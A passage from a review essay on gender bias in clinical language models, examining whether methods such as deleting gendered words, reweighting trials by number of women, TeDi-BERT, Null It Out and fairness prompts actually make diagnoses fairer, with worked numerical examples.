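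A separate experiment makes these results less encouraging for anyone who wants to hide gender while keeping the medical information. Minot and colleagues deleted 20 obvious gendered words by hand from a smaller set of about 1,300 notes. After one pass through the training data, BERT's score for guessing gender was −0.06, no better than chance, compared with 0.94 when the words were left in. After ten passes, it rose to 0.88. Clinical BERT, a version with extra training on hospital notes, recovered to 0.56. The remaining words still indicated gender, and the model only needed more training to use them. A low score after brief training is therefore weak evidence that the gender information is gone.

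*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues* found something similar in letters of recommendation for medical residency, the stage of training after medical school.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), classifiers still identified applicants' real gender with 63% accuracy after the researchers gave every applicant female names and pronouns. Deleting the adjectives, verbs and nouns that most strongly indicated gender lowered accuracy only to 60%.

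Removing gendered words may not make a model's errors more equal between the sexes, because those errors can differ for largely unrelated reasons. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, trained models to predict anxiety from the notes of a children's hospital in Cincinnati, which recorded patients' sex. Across five age groups, the models missed anxiety in girls more often than in boys, by 9 percentage points on average. When the researchers replaced names with labels such as "person1" and changed "she" and "he" to "they", the average gap grew slightly.

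The researchers gave the plausible explanation that boys' and girls' notes differed in much more than pronouns. Boys' notes were about 540 words longer and often came from different clinics. When the researchers instead removed the least informative 20% of sentences, the average gap fell by 27%.

Among five-year-olds, the gap fell from 13 points to 2, but mostly because the model got worse for boys, which is hard to call an advance in equity. The model missed 37% of anxious girls before debiasing and 36% after, while the share of anxious boys it missed rose from 24% to 34%. Among ten-year-olds, the gap widened from 8 points to 14. The models were also weak overall, with an average accuracy of 61% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

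Some researchers swap gendered words instead of deleting them. They add a copy about a man for every training sentence about a woman, and vice versa, so that the model learns from a balanced set. In medicine, this can create patients who could not exist, such as a man with an ovarian cyst. Ive and colleagues rejected swapping because it may produce unrealistic combinations of symptoms. Swapping can also cause problems outside medicine. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, note that swapped sentences often differ from real text, so training on them can damage a model's command of language. They have a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the sentences that are most ambiguous to the smaller model. This worked on general tests of stereotypes and fluency. It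 would not solve the medical problem, because a fluent, unambiguous account of a man's ovarian cyst could pass the filter.

### Giving more weight to trials with women

Deleting words can't teach a model anything new about women. In *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, Agmon, Gillis and colleagues (2022) started from the shortage of women in research. They matched 16,772 clinical trial abstracts with a public register that lists the number of women and men in each trial, by biological sex. Then they compared those numbers with the records of Maccabi, a large Israeli health provider. Women made up 51% of Maccabi's patients with liver cirrhosis but only 30% of the participants in trials on it. Trials sometimes overrepresented women instead. Women made up 56% of the patients with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, but 92% of the trial participants.

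The researchers could not rerun the trials, so they changed how much each abstract counted in training. Their rule sets the number of copies of an abstract by the number of women in the trial:

| Women in the trial | Copies in the training text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 |
| 11 to 100 | 10 |
| More than 100 | 20 |

Suppose the collection contains four abstracts of equal length, from trials with 0, 8, 60 and 400 women. Ordinary training uses one copy of each, so each makes up 25% of the text. The rule instead uses 0, 1, 10 and 20 copies, for a total of 31. The trial with 400 women then makes up 65% of the text, the one with 60 women 32%, and the one with 8 women 3%, while the trial without women disappears. The word2vec method then learns an embedding for each medical concept from the words around it, so the words that appear near "heart failure" in large trials with many women have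 the most influence on its embedding.

One weakness is that the rule depends on the number of women in a trial, not their share of the participants. A trial with 120 women and 900 men gets 20 copies, while one with 90 women and no men gets 10. So the rule also favors large trials, which tend to give more reliable results for everyone. Since the main comparison was with embeddings from unweighted abstracts, some of the benefit may come from the size of the trials rather than the women in them.

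Agmon and colleagues tested the embeddings on three prediction tasks. In the first, a small neural network predicted whether two diseases tend to occur together in women. They took the correct answers from Maccabi's records and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC rose from 0.81 with the ordinary embeddings to 0.86 with the weighted ones.

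The weighted embeddings did significantly better for 77 of 265 diseases and significantly worse for two, Alzheimer's disease and gastroenteritis. The AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91 for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, and from 0.59 to 0.80 for systemic lupus. These results are the study's best evidence that the method fills gaps in what a model has learned about women. But the task concerns statistical links between diseases, and it did not include men.

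The other two tasks used individual patients from MIMIC-III, and the benefits were much smaller. The average error in predicting length of hospital stay fell from 4.66 to 4.59 days for women, an improvement of less than two hours, and from 4.64 to 4.60 days for men, an improvement of about one hour. In predicting whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within 30 days, the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for women and by less for men, leaving the two sexes roughly level.

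### Using the trend over time

The weighting worked for word2vec, which gives each term one fixed embedding, but it did not suit BERT. In *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) instead trained a BERT model to represent older trials more like newer ones, because trials have included more women over time. They called it TeDi-BERT, for "temporal distribution matching".

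The old abstracts were from 2010 to 2013 and the new ones from 2016 to 2018, with a gap between them so that the two groups would be easier to tell apart. Training combines three goals. First, the model has to predict hidden words, as BERT models normally do. Second, a separate program, the discriminator, learns to predict from an abstract's embedding whether it is old or new, and the training rewards the BERT model for embeddings that make this prediction harder. Third, a penalty keeps the embeddings close to those of a fixed copy that had only the ordinary training. Without that penalty, the model could make the discriminator fail by giving every abstract the same meaningless embedding.

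With the weights that the researchers chose, the BERT model learns to minimize

0.4 × (word error) − 0.3 × (date error) + 0.3 × (drift)

The word error measures how badly the model predicts hidden words, and the date error measures how badly the discriminator predicts the period. The drift measures how far the embedding has moved from the fixed copy's embedding. Because of the minus sign, the BERT model's loss falls when the discriminator's error rises.

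In an example with invented numbers, the discriminator at first gives a 2011 abstract a 90% probability of being old, so the date error is −ln(0.9), or 0.11. If training changes the embedding so that this probability falls to 50%, the date error rises to −ln(0.5), or 0.69.

| Embedding of the 2011 abstract | Word error | Date error | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 1.03 |
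| After a small change | 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| After a large change | 2.5 | 0.69 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

The small change gives the lowest total, so training favors it. The large change hides the date equally well but moves too far from the original meaning.

This procedure matches old abstracts to new ones in every respect, including new drugs and changes in how researchers write. This is supposed to give the model better knowledge about women too, although the procedure doesn't include information on how many women took part in a trial.

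Agmon and colleagues compared TeDi-BERT with a BERT model that had ordinary training on clinical trial abstracts from 2010 to 2018. They used the same two hospital tasks as in the earlier study:

| Task | Patients | Ordinary medical BERT | TeDi-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to intensive care or death within 30 days (AUROC, higher is better) | Women | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| | Men | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Length of stay (average error in days, lower is better) | Women | 4.62 | 4.56 |
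| | Men | 4.60 | 4.54 |

To two decimal places, the model's accuracy rose by the same small amount for women and men on both tasks, so the gap between the sexes did not change. Agmon and colleagues reasonably take the equal gains as a sign that reducing bias need not make the model less accurate for men. But one would also expect equal gains if newer trials were simply better. The researchers did find an especially large improvement in predicting length of stay for women from ethnic minorities, which fits their explanation better.

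They also tried balancing the number of men and women in the training data for the hospital tasks, where women made up 44% of patients. Discarding men's records until the numbers were equal made predictions of readmission worse for both sexes. Adding artificial records of women improved predictions of readmission but not of length of stay. The imbalance was mild to begin with, so these methods had little to correct.

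### Whether a clinical model should keep gender

Agmon and colleagues argue on physiological grounds that developers should not erase gender from clinical models. Diseases can vary in frequency and symptoms between women and men, and the same dose of a drug can affect them differently. Zolpidem, a sleeping pill, takes longer to leave women's bodies and can impair their driving the next day. A model that advised on the dose without using the patient's sex could put women at risk.

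In the TeDi-BERT paper, Agmon and colleagues describe methods that erase gender as aiming for demographic parity, a fairness criterion under which a model's predictions don't depend on the patient's gender. This makes sense for deciding who gets a loan, but in medicine it would require a model to predict a disease equally often in women and men even when one sex has it more often.

They backed the argument with an experiment on a method called Null It Out, which removes gender from embeddings directly. The idea goes back to the 2016 work on "programmer" by Bolukbasi and colleagues. If **g** is a direction of length 1 that separates "he" from "she", the new embedding of a word **w** is

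**w** − (**w** · **g**)**g**

which subtracts the part of **w** that points along **g**. Imagine embeddings of only two numbers, with gender as the first:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.4, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| ovary | (0.8, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| prostate | (−0.8, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

Subtracting the gender component from every word removes the stereotype about nurses, but it also removes the gender information that distinguishes "ovary" from "prostate". Bolukbasi and colleagues applied the subtraction only to words that ought to be neutral. This protects "ovary", but Schaefer and Roberts point out that it depends on a classifier that can identify the neutral words without error.

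Real embeddings also spread information about gender across multiple numbers. In *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), researchers trained a classifier to predict gender from a BERT model's embeddings. It was about 77% accurate using only the most informative number in the embedding, and still above 92% using all the others without it. *Null It Out* therefore repeats the subtraction, looking for a new gender direction each time.

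Agmon and colleagues ran 35 rounds of debiasing on their medical BERT model, using the most feminine and most masculine names of diseases and drugs. A simple classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 93% to 37%, so the method removed the gender signal it targeted. But the model's predictions got worse on both hospital tasks, and for length of stay they were worse than those of a BERT model with no medical training.

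This shows that erasing gender can do real damage, but the test was harsh. The words were names of diseases and drugs, whose "gender" is largely medical knowledge about who gets the disease or takes the drug. The embeddings had only 128 dimensions, so 35 rounds could remove more than a quarter of them. Removing 35 random directions might also have hurt performance, and without that comparison it is unclear how much of the loss was due to removing gender. The prediction models also received patients' demographic details separately, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a system doesn't know the patient's sex.

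Evidence from emergency triage suggests the opposite. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to reproduce the urgency scores in American emergency records. In a gender-swap test, the female version of a case was 2.2 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent score. The researchers then removed the sex field, replaced gendered wording in the notes with neutral wording, and retrained the model.

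The average difference between male and female patients' scores fell from 0.033 of a level to almost nothing. Agreement with the recorded scores rose from 0.60 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unlike the classifiers that relearned gender from hospital notes, this model apparently made little use of any indirect clues to gender that remained.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues stress that the original bias was small, and they tried the retraining only on the American data. Matching the recorded scores is a limited standard, because a model that does so reproduces any bias in them. An average over 38,216 patients can also hide failures in the few whose correct score depends on their sex, such as a woman whose abdominal pain might be an ectopic pregnancy.

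Schaefer and Roberts respond to the worry about lost information by neutralizing only pronouns that refer to occupations, so a patient with ovarian cancer remains "she". This is a good reply, because a model doesn't need to assume that surgeons are men in order to diagnose anyone. Changing 1,400 abstracts is also unlikely to have removed much medical knowledge from MOBERT, although nobody has tested that. But because the method changes only pronouns for occupations, it doesn't address any bias against patients.

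Much of the disagreement is therefore about different targets. The case for keeping gender is strong for the embeddings of diseases and drugs, and for decisions that depend on anatomy or dose. It is weaker for a task like triage, where the recorded scores were just as predictable without gender. It has no force against neutral pronouns for surgeons. The three kinds of bias call for different treatment, and no method here covers them all:

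| Method | Stereotypes about occupations | Gaps in knowledge about women | Different answers for otherwise identical patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBERT | Reduces them, less so for nurses | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Deleting gendered words from notes | Not a target | Out of reach | Could reduce them, but untested |
| Retraining a triage model on neutral notes | Not a target | Out of reach | Removed the average gap in one dataset |
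| Weighting trials by number of women | Not a target | Reduces them on some tasks | Not a target |
| TeDi-BERT | Not a target | May reduce them, with equal gains for men | Not a target |

For Ruth, the hypothetical patient with a heart attack, the better approach depends on why the system fails her. If it ranks her as less urgent because the note says "woman", neutral notes could help. If it has learned too little about how heart attacks present in women, she would need something closer to the weighted embeddings. In either case, the right threshold for her troponin test depends on her sex. A hospital could in principle hide her sex from the part of the system that ranks urgency and still pass it to the part that interprets the blood test, but none of these studies tested this.

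## Whether a debiased model gives fairer diagnoses

Most debiasing projects measure success on the model itself. MOBERT's developers, for example, counted the pronouns it predicted. Premise 3 also requires the system's diagnoses to become fairer, because patients can't benefit otherwise. Most tests of whether debiased models make fairer decisions come from outside medicine, but they help explain why the clinical results are so mixed.

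### Scores for the model and scores for the task

Counting predicted pronouns is an intrinsic measure, because it involves no practical task. The most common intrinsic measure for embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words lie to male and female words. Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With one word in each set and some invented numbers, it works like this:

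| Word | Average similarity to male words | Average similarity to female words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| office | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| home | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Subtracting one difference from the other gives 0.30. The full test then divides this result by a standard deviation. A score of zero would mean that "office" and "home" have the same association with gender.

An extrinsic measure scores a model on a practical task. Suppose a system reads the notes of 100 women and 100 men who are having heart attacks, and flags 70 of the women and 85 of the men. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 70% for women and 85% for men, so the recall gap is 15 percentage points.

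A debiasing method could reduce the WEAT score to zero without changing those 15 points. The score may measure the wrong association, since a link between men and offices has no obvious relevance to heart attacks. The training data for the task can also reintroduce the bias. If doctors recorded "anxiety" for women who were having heart attacks, a model trained on those records will learn the same mistake, even if it was neutral beforehand. Or the method may only hide the bias, leaving enough traces of gender for a later component to recover it, as happened when Minot and colleagues deleted gendered words from hospital notes.

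### Early studies found little connection

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in word embeddings is related to bias in the systems that use them. They made more and less biased versions of two common kinds of fixed word embeddings and built a system from each. Some systems had to identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system links "she" to the nurse instead of the farmer. Other systems had to detect hate speech in English or Spanish.

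Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores rarely predicted bias in practice. Models with worse scores made more unequal errors in only a handful of the experimental conditions. Most conditions showed either no correlation or a negative one, in which models with better scores were more biased.

In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) made three debiased versions of each of seven BERT-type models, giving 28 models including the originals. One method removed gender information from the embeddings, another trained the model on sentences with the genders swapped, and the third switched off more of the network at random during training to discourage accidental associations.

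All three methods reduced bias on three intrinsic measures. On the extrinsic measures, which test bias in practical tasks, bias generally fell for rating how similar two sentences are, but it rose for predicting people's occupations from their biographies and for judging whether one sentence implies another. The researchers also ranked the 28 models on every measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. After the models had trained on the tasks, only one of the nine pairings of an intrinsic with an extrinsic measure showed a significant correlation, with a tau of 0.38.

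Task training was part of the problem. Kaneko and colleagues measured bias in two models and their debiased versions every 500 training steps, and it rose in all of them. The training examples were unbalanced, with 35,412 masculine words in the biographies and 20,720 feminine ones. Labels can also carry bias. "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are harmless sentences, but labeling the first as implying the second teaches the model that nurses are women. The clinical equivalent would be labeling a neutral description of a woman's chest tightness as "anxiety".

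Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) found in *How Far Can It Go?* that debiasing can also hide gender information without removing it. They trained a simple classifier to tell the embeddings of words like "she" from those of words like "he", then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". If debiasing had succeeded, the classifier could only have guessed. With one method, it was less confident than on the original model but almost as accurate. A method could also do well on one of the study's two intrinsic measures and badly on the other.

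None of the three methods significantly narrowed the gap between women and men in how often the system recognised a person's occupation. Deleting or swapping gendered words in the text used to train the system for this task worked better. This suggests that, for a hospital training a BERT-type model on its own notes, the notes matter at least as much as the choice of a debiased model.

### Newer models show more transfer

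Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argued that these findings don't apply to models that people use by writing instructions. They tested Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models on sentences that contain two occupations and a pronoun. For each occupation, they recorded how much more often a model picked it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They first gave the model plain text to continue, then a multiple-choice question. The pattern across 40 occupations hardly changed between the two formats, with a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

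The correlation between bias before and after prompting is good evidence that stereotypes survive prompting, but weaker evidence that reducing them would make a system fairer, because it compares occupations within one model, while the earlier studies compared different versions of a model. If the bias for three occupations changed from 40, 20 and −30 points to 20, 10 and −15, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though the bias had halved. Similarly, the larger Llama model's average bias fell from 22% to 10%, while the correlation was 0.94. The test also used the same sentences before and after prompting, which makes a close match less surprising. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause.

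Prompts designed to reduce the bias had different effects on different models. One technique, which replaces gendered words with neutral placeholders, cut the smaller Llama model's average bias from about 28% to 6% and lowered the correlation to 0.69. In the other three models, the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, came closer to testing cause and effect. They changed the models' stereotypes and then measured how fair the models were at other tasks. Their training questions had two possible answers, as in "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" or "men" to choose from. The training does four things at once:

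- It lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer.
- It raises the probability of the other answer.
- It penalises any difference between the two probabilities.
- It keeps the model's answers to neutral prompts close to the original ones.

Without the penalty for differences, the training could overcorrect. An older version of the method made Google's Gemma 2 produce the opposite stereotype every time. With the penalty, the probabilities for Llama 3.1 went from 0.78 and 0.22 to 0.53 and 0.47.

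The researchers then trained Llama, Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-3 to predict people's income, employment and credit risk from short descriptions that included their sex. They measured fairness in three ways for each model and task, and 23 of the 27 results improved. Many of the improvements were small. On the income task, for example, Llama's gap in error rates between women and men fell from 0.300 to 0.280. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

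On credit risk, Llama's gap in overall accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.084, but its gap in error rates grew from 0.130 to 0.240. Arzaghi and colleagues therefore do not claim a direct relationship between the intrinsic scores and fairness on a task.

| Study | Models | How the researchers adapted them to a task | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Fixed word embeddings | Trained a separate system on the embeddings | Intrinsic and task bias across hundreds of versions | No reliable correlation |
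| Kaneko and colleagues | 28 BERT-type models | Retrained the whole model | Rankings on intrinsic and task measures | Weak correlations |
| Tokpo and colleagues | BERT and ALBERT | Trained them on the task | Task bias with and without debiasing | No consistent improvement |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral | Wrote prompts | The same occupations before and after prompting | Correlations of at least 0.94 |
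| Arzaghi and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 | Trained a small set of added numbers | Task bias with and without debiasing | 23 of 27 results improved |

These studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. It may be the method of adaptation. Retraining a whole model on biased examples could teach it a stereotype again, whereas prompting it or training only a small addition leaves its original internal numbers unchanged. The match between the measures probably matters too. Sivakumar and colleagues used a single measure throughout, while Arzaghi and colleagues debiased their models on questions about money and then tested them on income and credit.

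If that is right, debiasing is more likely to affect diagnoses when a hospital prompts a chat model than when it retrains a model like MOBERT on its own records. It would also help if the debiasing addressed women's and men's symptoms rather than the pronouns used for surgeons. But none of the five studies included a medical task.

### Equal error rates and equal answers

Researchers judge the fairness of a diagnostic system mainly by two standards. Equal error rates means that the system misses the same share of sick women as of sick men, and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones. For the sick patients, this is

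P(flagged | heart attack, woman) = P(flagged | heart attack, man)

Equal answers means that a patient's result stays the same when only the recorded gender changes, which is what a gender-swap test checks.

Removing information about sex from a diagnostic system can create a gap in how often it detects illness in women and men. Suppose 100 women and 100 men are having heart attacks. Sixty of the women and 80 of the men have crushing chest pain, and the rest have vaguer symptoms such as nausea. The system flags everyone with crushing pain. For patients with vague symptoms, it takes sex into account and flags half of the women but none of the men, so it catches 80 heart attacks in each group. Developers then remove all information about sex and retrain the system. It now flags a quarter of both the women and the men with vague symptoms, so it catches 70 heart attacks in women and 85 in men.

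| | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Women with crushing pain flagged | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Women with vague symptoms flagged | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Men with crushing pain flagged | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Men with vague symptoms flagged | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Recall in women | 80% | 70% |
| Recall in men | 80% | 85% |
| Recall gap | 0 points | 15 points |
| Answers that change when the gender is swapped | 30 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

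Before debiasing, swapping the patient's gender changes 30 answers. Twenty women would lose their flag if they were described as men, and ten men would gain one if they were described as women. After debiasing, the swap changes no answers, but the system misses ten more women than before. By contrast, the revised liver score fails the gender-swap test but can make errors more equal between women and men.

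Tokpo and colleagues found that the two standards generally improved together on the biographies task. But one of their debiasing methods significantly improved the answers to swapped biographies without significantly narrowing the gap in correct answers.

Giving equal answers is the easier standard to test because it doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis, and researchers still rely on it. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that adds one phrase to an emergency case, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter, and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Since the symptoms and expected needs stay the same, a change is hard to justify.

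Equal answers aren't right for every question, though. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders reviewed answers to pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity and judged that 91% of the answers should have been the same within a pair. A difference could be appropriate in the rest. For questions about sex and diagnosis, one such case is a possible ectopic pregnancy.

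Equal error rates matter more for a woman who needs the system to catch her heart attack, but researchers can only count the cases that someone has diagnosed. Suppose doctors correctly record 80 of 100 heart attacks in women and 90 of 100 in men, and a system finds 90% of the recorded cases in each sex but none of the others. Measured recall is 90% for both sexes, but the system has found 72 of the 100 heart attacks in women and 81 of the 100 in men, a gap of 9 percentage points that doesn't appear in the records.

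### Debiasing a model trained on hospital notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) ran one of the broadest tests of debiasing on clinical predictions. They took SciBERT, a BERT-type model trained on scientific papers, trained it further on intensive care notes from MIMIC-III, and used its embeddings for 57 prediction tasks. One task was to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The other 56 covered 25 groups of conditions, such as heart attack and pneumonia, and three broader categories, each predicted once from all the notes and once from an early note alone.

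The extra training changed the model's gender associations. The researchers gave both versions sentences about eight topics that left the patient's gender blank, and measured how much each topic shifted the probability of male and female words. SciBERT showed a significant difference between the sexes for two topics, and the hospital version for seven. All seven leaned towards men, including high blood pressure, which is about equally common in women and men in the general population. About 56% of the patients with high blood pressure in the hospital database were men, so the model had picked up a modest imbalance in its data.

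To debias the model, Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training, much as in TeDi-BERT, but their discriminator was trained to predict the patient's gender instead of an abstract's date. They aimed for an embedding with as little information about gender as possible.

The researchers then counted the tasks with a statistically significant gap between women and men. Specificity is the share of patients without a condition whom the system does not flag.

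| | Original model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a recall gap | 13 | 9 |
| of which better for men | 8 | 5 |
| Tasks with a specificity gap | 20 | 20 |
| of which better for men | 16 | 14 |

Debiasing barely changed predictive performance, and it only slightly reduced the number of significant gender gaps in recall. Gaps that disadvantaged women fell from eight to five, and those that disadvantaged men fell from five to four. Even this may overstate the change, because a gap drops out of the count once it is no longer significant, even if it has barely shrunk. With 57 tasks, about three gaps would reach significance by chance alone. Zhang and colleagues considered the improvement insufficient for medical use.

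A likely reason for the result is that the embeddings still contained information about gender. The discriminator failed to detect the patient's gender during training, but a new classifier could still extract it from the finished embeddings. The model can't have relearned gender associations from the diagnostic tasks, because the researchers froze its weights before training the classifiers for them. Some of the gaps may also have had causes other than gendered associations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that women in the data may have had more complicated combinations of illnesses, which would make any single disease harder to predict even with gender removed from the embeddings.

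The correct answers also came from billing codes the hospital assigned after each stay, so the recall figures leave out conditions that doctors missed.

### Prompts and fine-tuning

Chat models allow simpler methods, such as telling the model to be fair. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz tested this on difficult cases from a medical journal, each with a question and four possible answers. They left out cases about pregnancy and women's health, and wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions of the rest. One prompt added an instruction to avoid bias, and another also told the model to reason step by step. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the plain question.

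| Model | Instruction only, male version | Instruction only, female version | With reasoning, male version | With reasoning, female version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | −3.83 | −3.90 | +1.74 | −0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.46 | −0.07 | −1.40 | −1.42 |
| Gemini | −0.30 | +0.36 | +2.09 | +0.63 |
| Llama 3 | −0.50 | −2.14 | −0.37 | −2.14 |

Prompts meant to make the models fairer helped the male version more than the female version, or hurt it less, in seven of the eight comparisons. Two of those seven differences were smaller than a tenth of a point, so the results don't prove that fairness prompts harm women. Whether the prompts widened the gap also depends on which version scored higher without them, and that varied between experiments. But no prompt reliably improved the answers for women, and their scores rose in only two of the eight comparisons.

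The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, or trained the existing model further, on 1,409 examples balanced across genders and ethnic groups. They report that this reduced gender bias, and their summary measures improved. One of these, which measures how unevenly errors fall across groups, dropped from 0.02 to 0.01.

The accuracy figures are less impressive. Before the training, the model was 2.49 points more accurate on female versions than on neutral ones, and 0.93 points more accurate on male versions. Afterwards, it was 2.49 points less accurate on female versions than on neutral ones, and 3.49 points less accurate on male versions. The gap between female and male versions shrank from 1.56 points to 1.00, with the model more accurate on female versions both times. Because these figures are relative to the neutral versions, they don't show whether the model's accuracy on female or male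 versions actually fell.

The differences between ethnic groups grew, even though the training examples were balanced. These figures compare each group with cases that gave no ethnicity:

| Ethnicity in the case | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | −0.98 | +5.48 |
| Asian | −3.47 | +2.51 |
| Black | +2.48 | −2.44 |
| Hispanic | −1.49 | +2.51 |
| White | −3.47 | +1.52 |

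The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups rose from about 6 points to 8, and cases with Black patients went from the most accurate to the least. A system with a slightly smaller gender gap could therefore be worse for a Black woman. A hospital that checked only the gender results would have missed these changes.

Benkirane and colleagues also measured how masculine or feminine the models' written explanations were, using a gender direction in their embeddings. Averaged across specialties, the score for female patients fell from 3.02 to 0.13 after a separate round of fine-tuning. But in cardiology, the specialty most relevant to women's heart attacks, the explanations already leaned masculine and became more so, moving from −1.24 to −1.94. It is unclear what these scores mean for care, and the researchers acknowledge that no healthcare professionals took part in the study.

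Debiasing can improve a model's bias score without anyone knowing whether its predictions became fairer, as a study of other kinds of bias shows. Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi (2024), in *Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models*, tested 15 models for links between social groups and diseases. The most effective debiasing method improved the bias score in 51 of 60 tests. In four biomedical models, it lowered accuracy on questions about research abstracts by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points. But the researchers reported only overall results on the practical tasks and did not compare groups of patients.

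Xie and colleagues' measure of racial bias also counted a link between Black patients and sickle cell anemia as a stereotype. The disease is much more common in Black Americans, and a doctor would want a model to reflect that. The researchers accept that some associations are medically necessary and leave it to medical professionals to decide which. A score that treats every association as bias will reward removing useful facts from a model.

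The most encouraging clinical result still comes from the triage model that Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained on gender-neutral notes. They changed the data for the task itself, the approach that also worked best for Tokpo and colleagues. The model's scores for men and women were equal on average, but it may still have ranked a larger share of urgent cases too low in one sex.

The clinical evidence supports premise 3 only for particular systems and standards of fairness. It is also old for this field. Zhang and colleagues used a small model from before the chatbot era, and Benkirane and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may more reliably follow an instruction to be fair.

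### When a gap closes because men do worse

A smaller gap in errors does not necessarily help women. The system at the beginning of this section found 70 of 100 heart attacks in women and 85 of 100 in men. If a change made it find only 70 of 100 in men, the gap would close, but the system would still miss 30 of 100 heart attacks in women.

| | Found in women | Found in men | Gap | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
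| Original system | 70 | 85 | 15 | 45 |
| Gets worse for men | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Gets better for women | 85 | 85 | 0 | 30 |
| Gets better for both, especially men | 80 | 97 | 17 | 23 |

The systems in the second and third rows both have no gap, so a study that reported only the gap would rate them equally. Yet in the second row, fifteen more men go undiagnosed and no women are better off. The system in the last row has the widest gap, but women do better under it than under the original system.

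Real results can resemble the second row, as they did for the five-year-olds in Ive and colleagues' childhood anxiety study. In Arzaghi and colleagues' credit-risk experiment, Phi-3's gap in error rates nearly halved, from 0.214 to 0.109, but its overall accuracy fell from 68.0% to 65.5%.

Some people might accept worse results for men in exchange for equality. Zhang and colleagues question whether it would be ethical to use a "fairer" model that worsens one group's results to improve another's, and they leave the decision to healthcare providers in each case. If the model detects a disease in ten fewer men but ten more women, providers have a real choice to make, and the answer may depend on how badly each group was doing before. If it detects the disease in no more women than before, no benefit offsets the harm to men.

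Diagnoses, unlike donor livers, are not usually scarce. A liver given to a woman can't go to a man, so equalising their chances can require him to wait longer. But missing the heart attack of the man in the next bay would not help Ruth unless the hospital had only one bed left on its cardiac ward.

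## Whether debiasing improves literature search

Schaefer and Roberts proposed testing MOBERT in literature search as well as in diagnosis. For search, premise 3 is true only if debiasing helps the system find the evidence doctors need to care for women. Most researchers who have debiased search systems instead measured how often the top results mention women and men.

### The search tools clinicians use

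Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of 950,000 American doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The clinicians sent it 270 million queries, only 13.9% of which concerned diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the same study, reports that 33.1% concerned treatment. It also reports that three of the study's authors work for the company, and that the study did not measure the answers' accuracy or their effect on patients.

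In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of physicians said they used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. According to the Miami Herald, AI products for clinicians include ChatGPT for Clinicians and a chatbot from UpToDate, a long-established reference work. None of the debiasing experiments below tested any of these products.

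### How a search tool ranks papers

A neural search system turns the clinician's question into an embedding and compares it with the embedding of each abstract. One common way to score the match is to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Imagine an embedding with just three numbers, each with a clear meaning:

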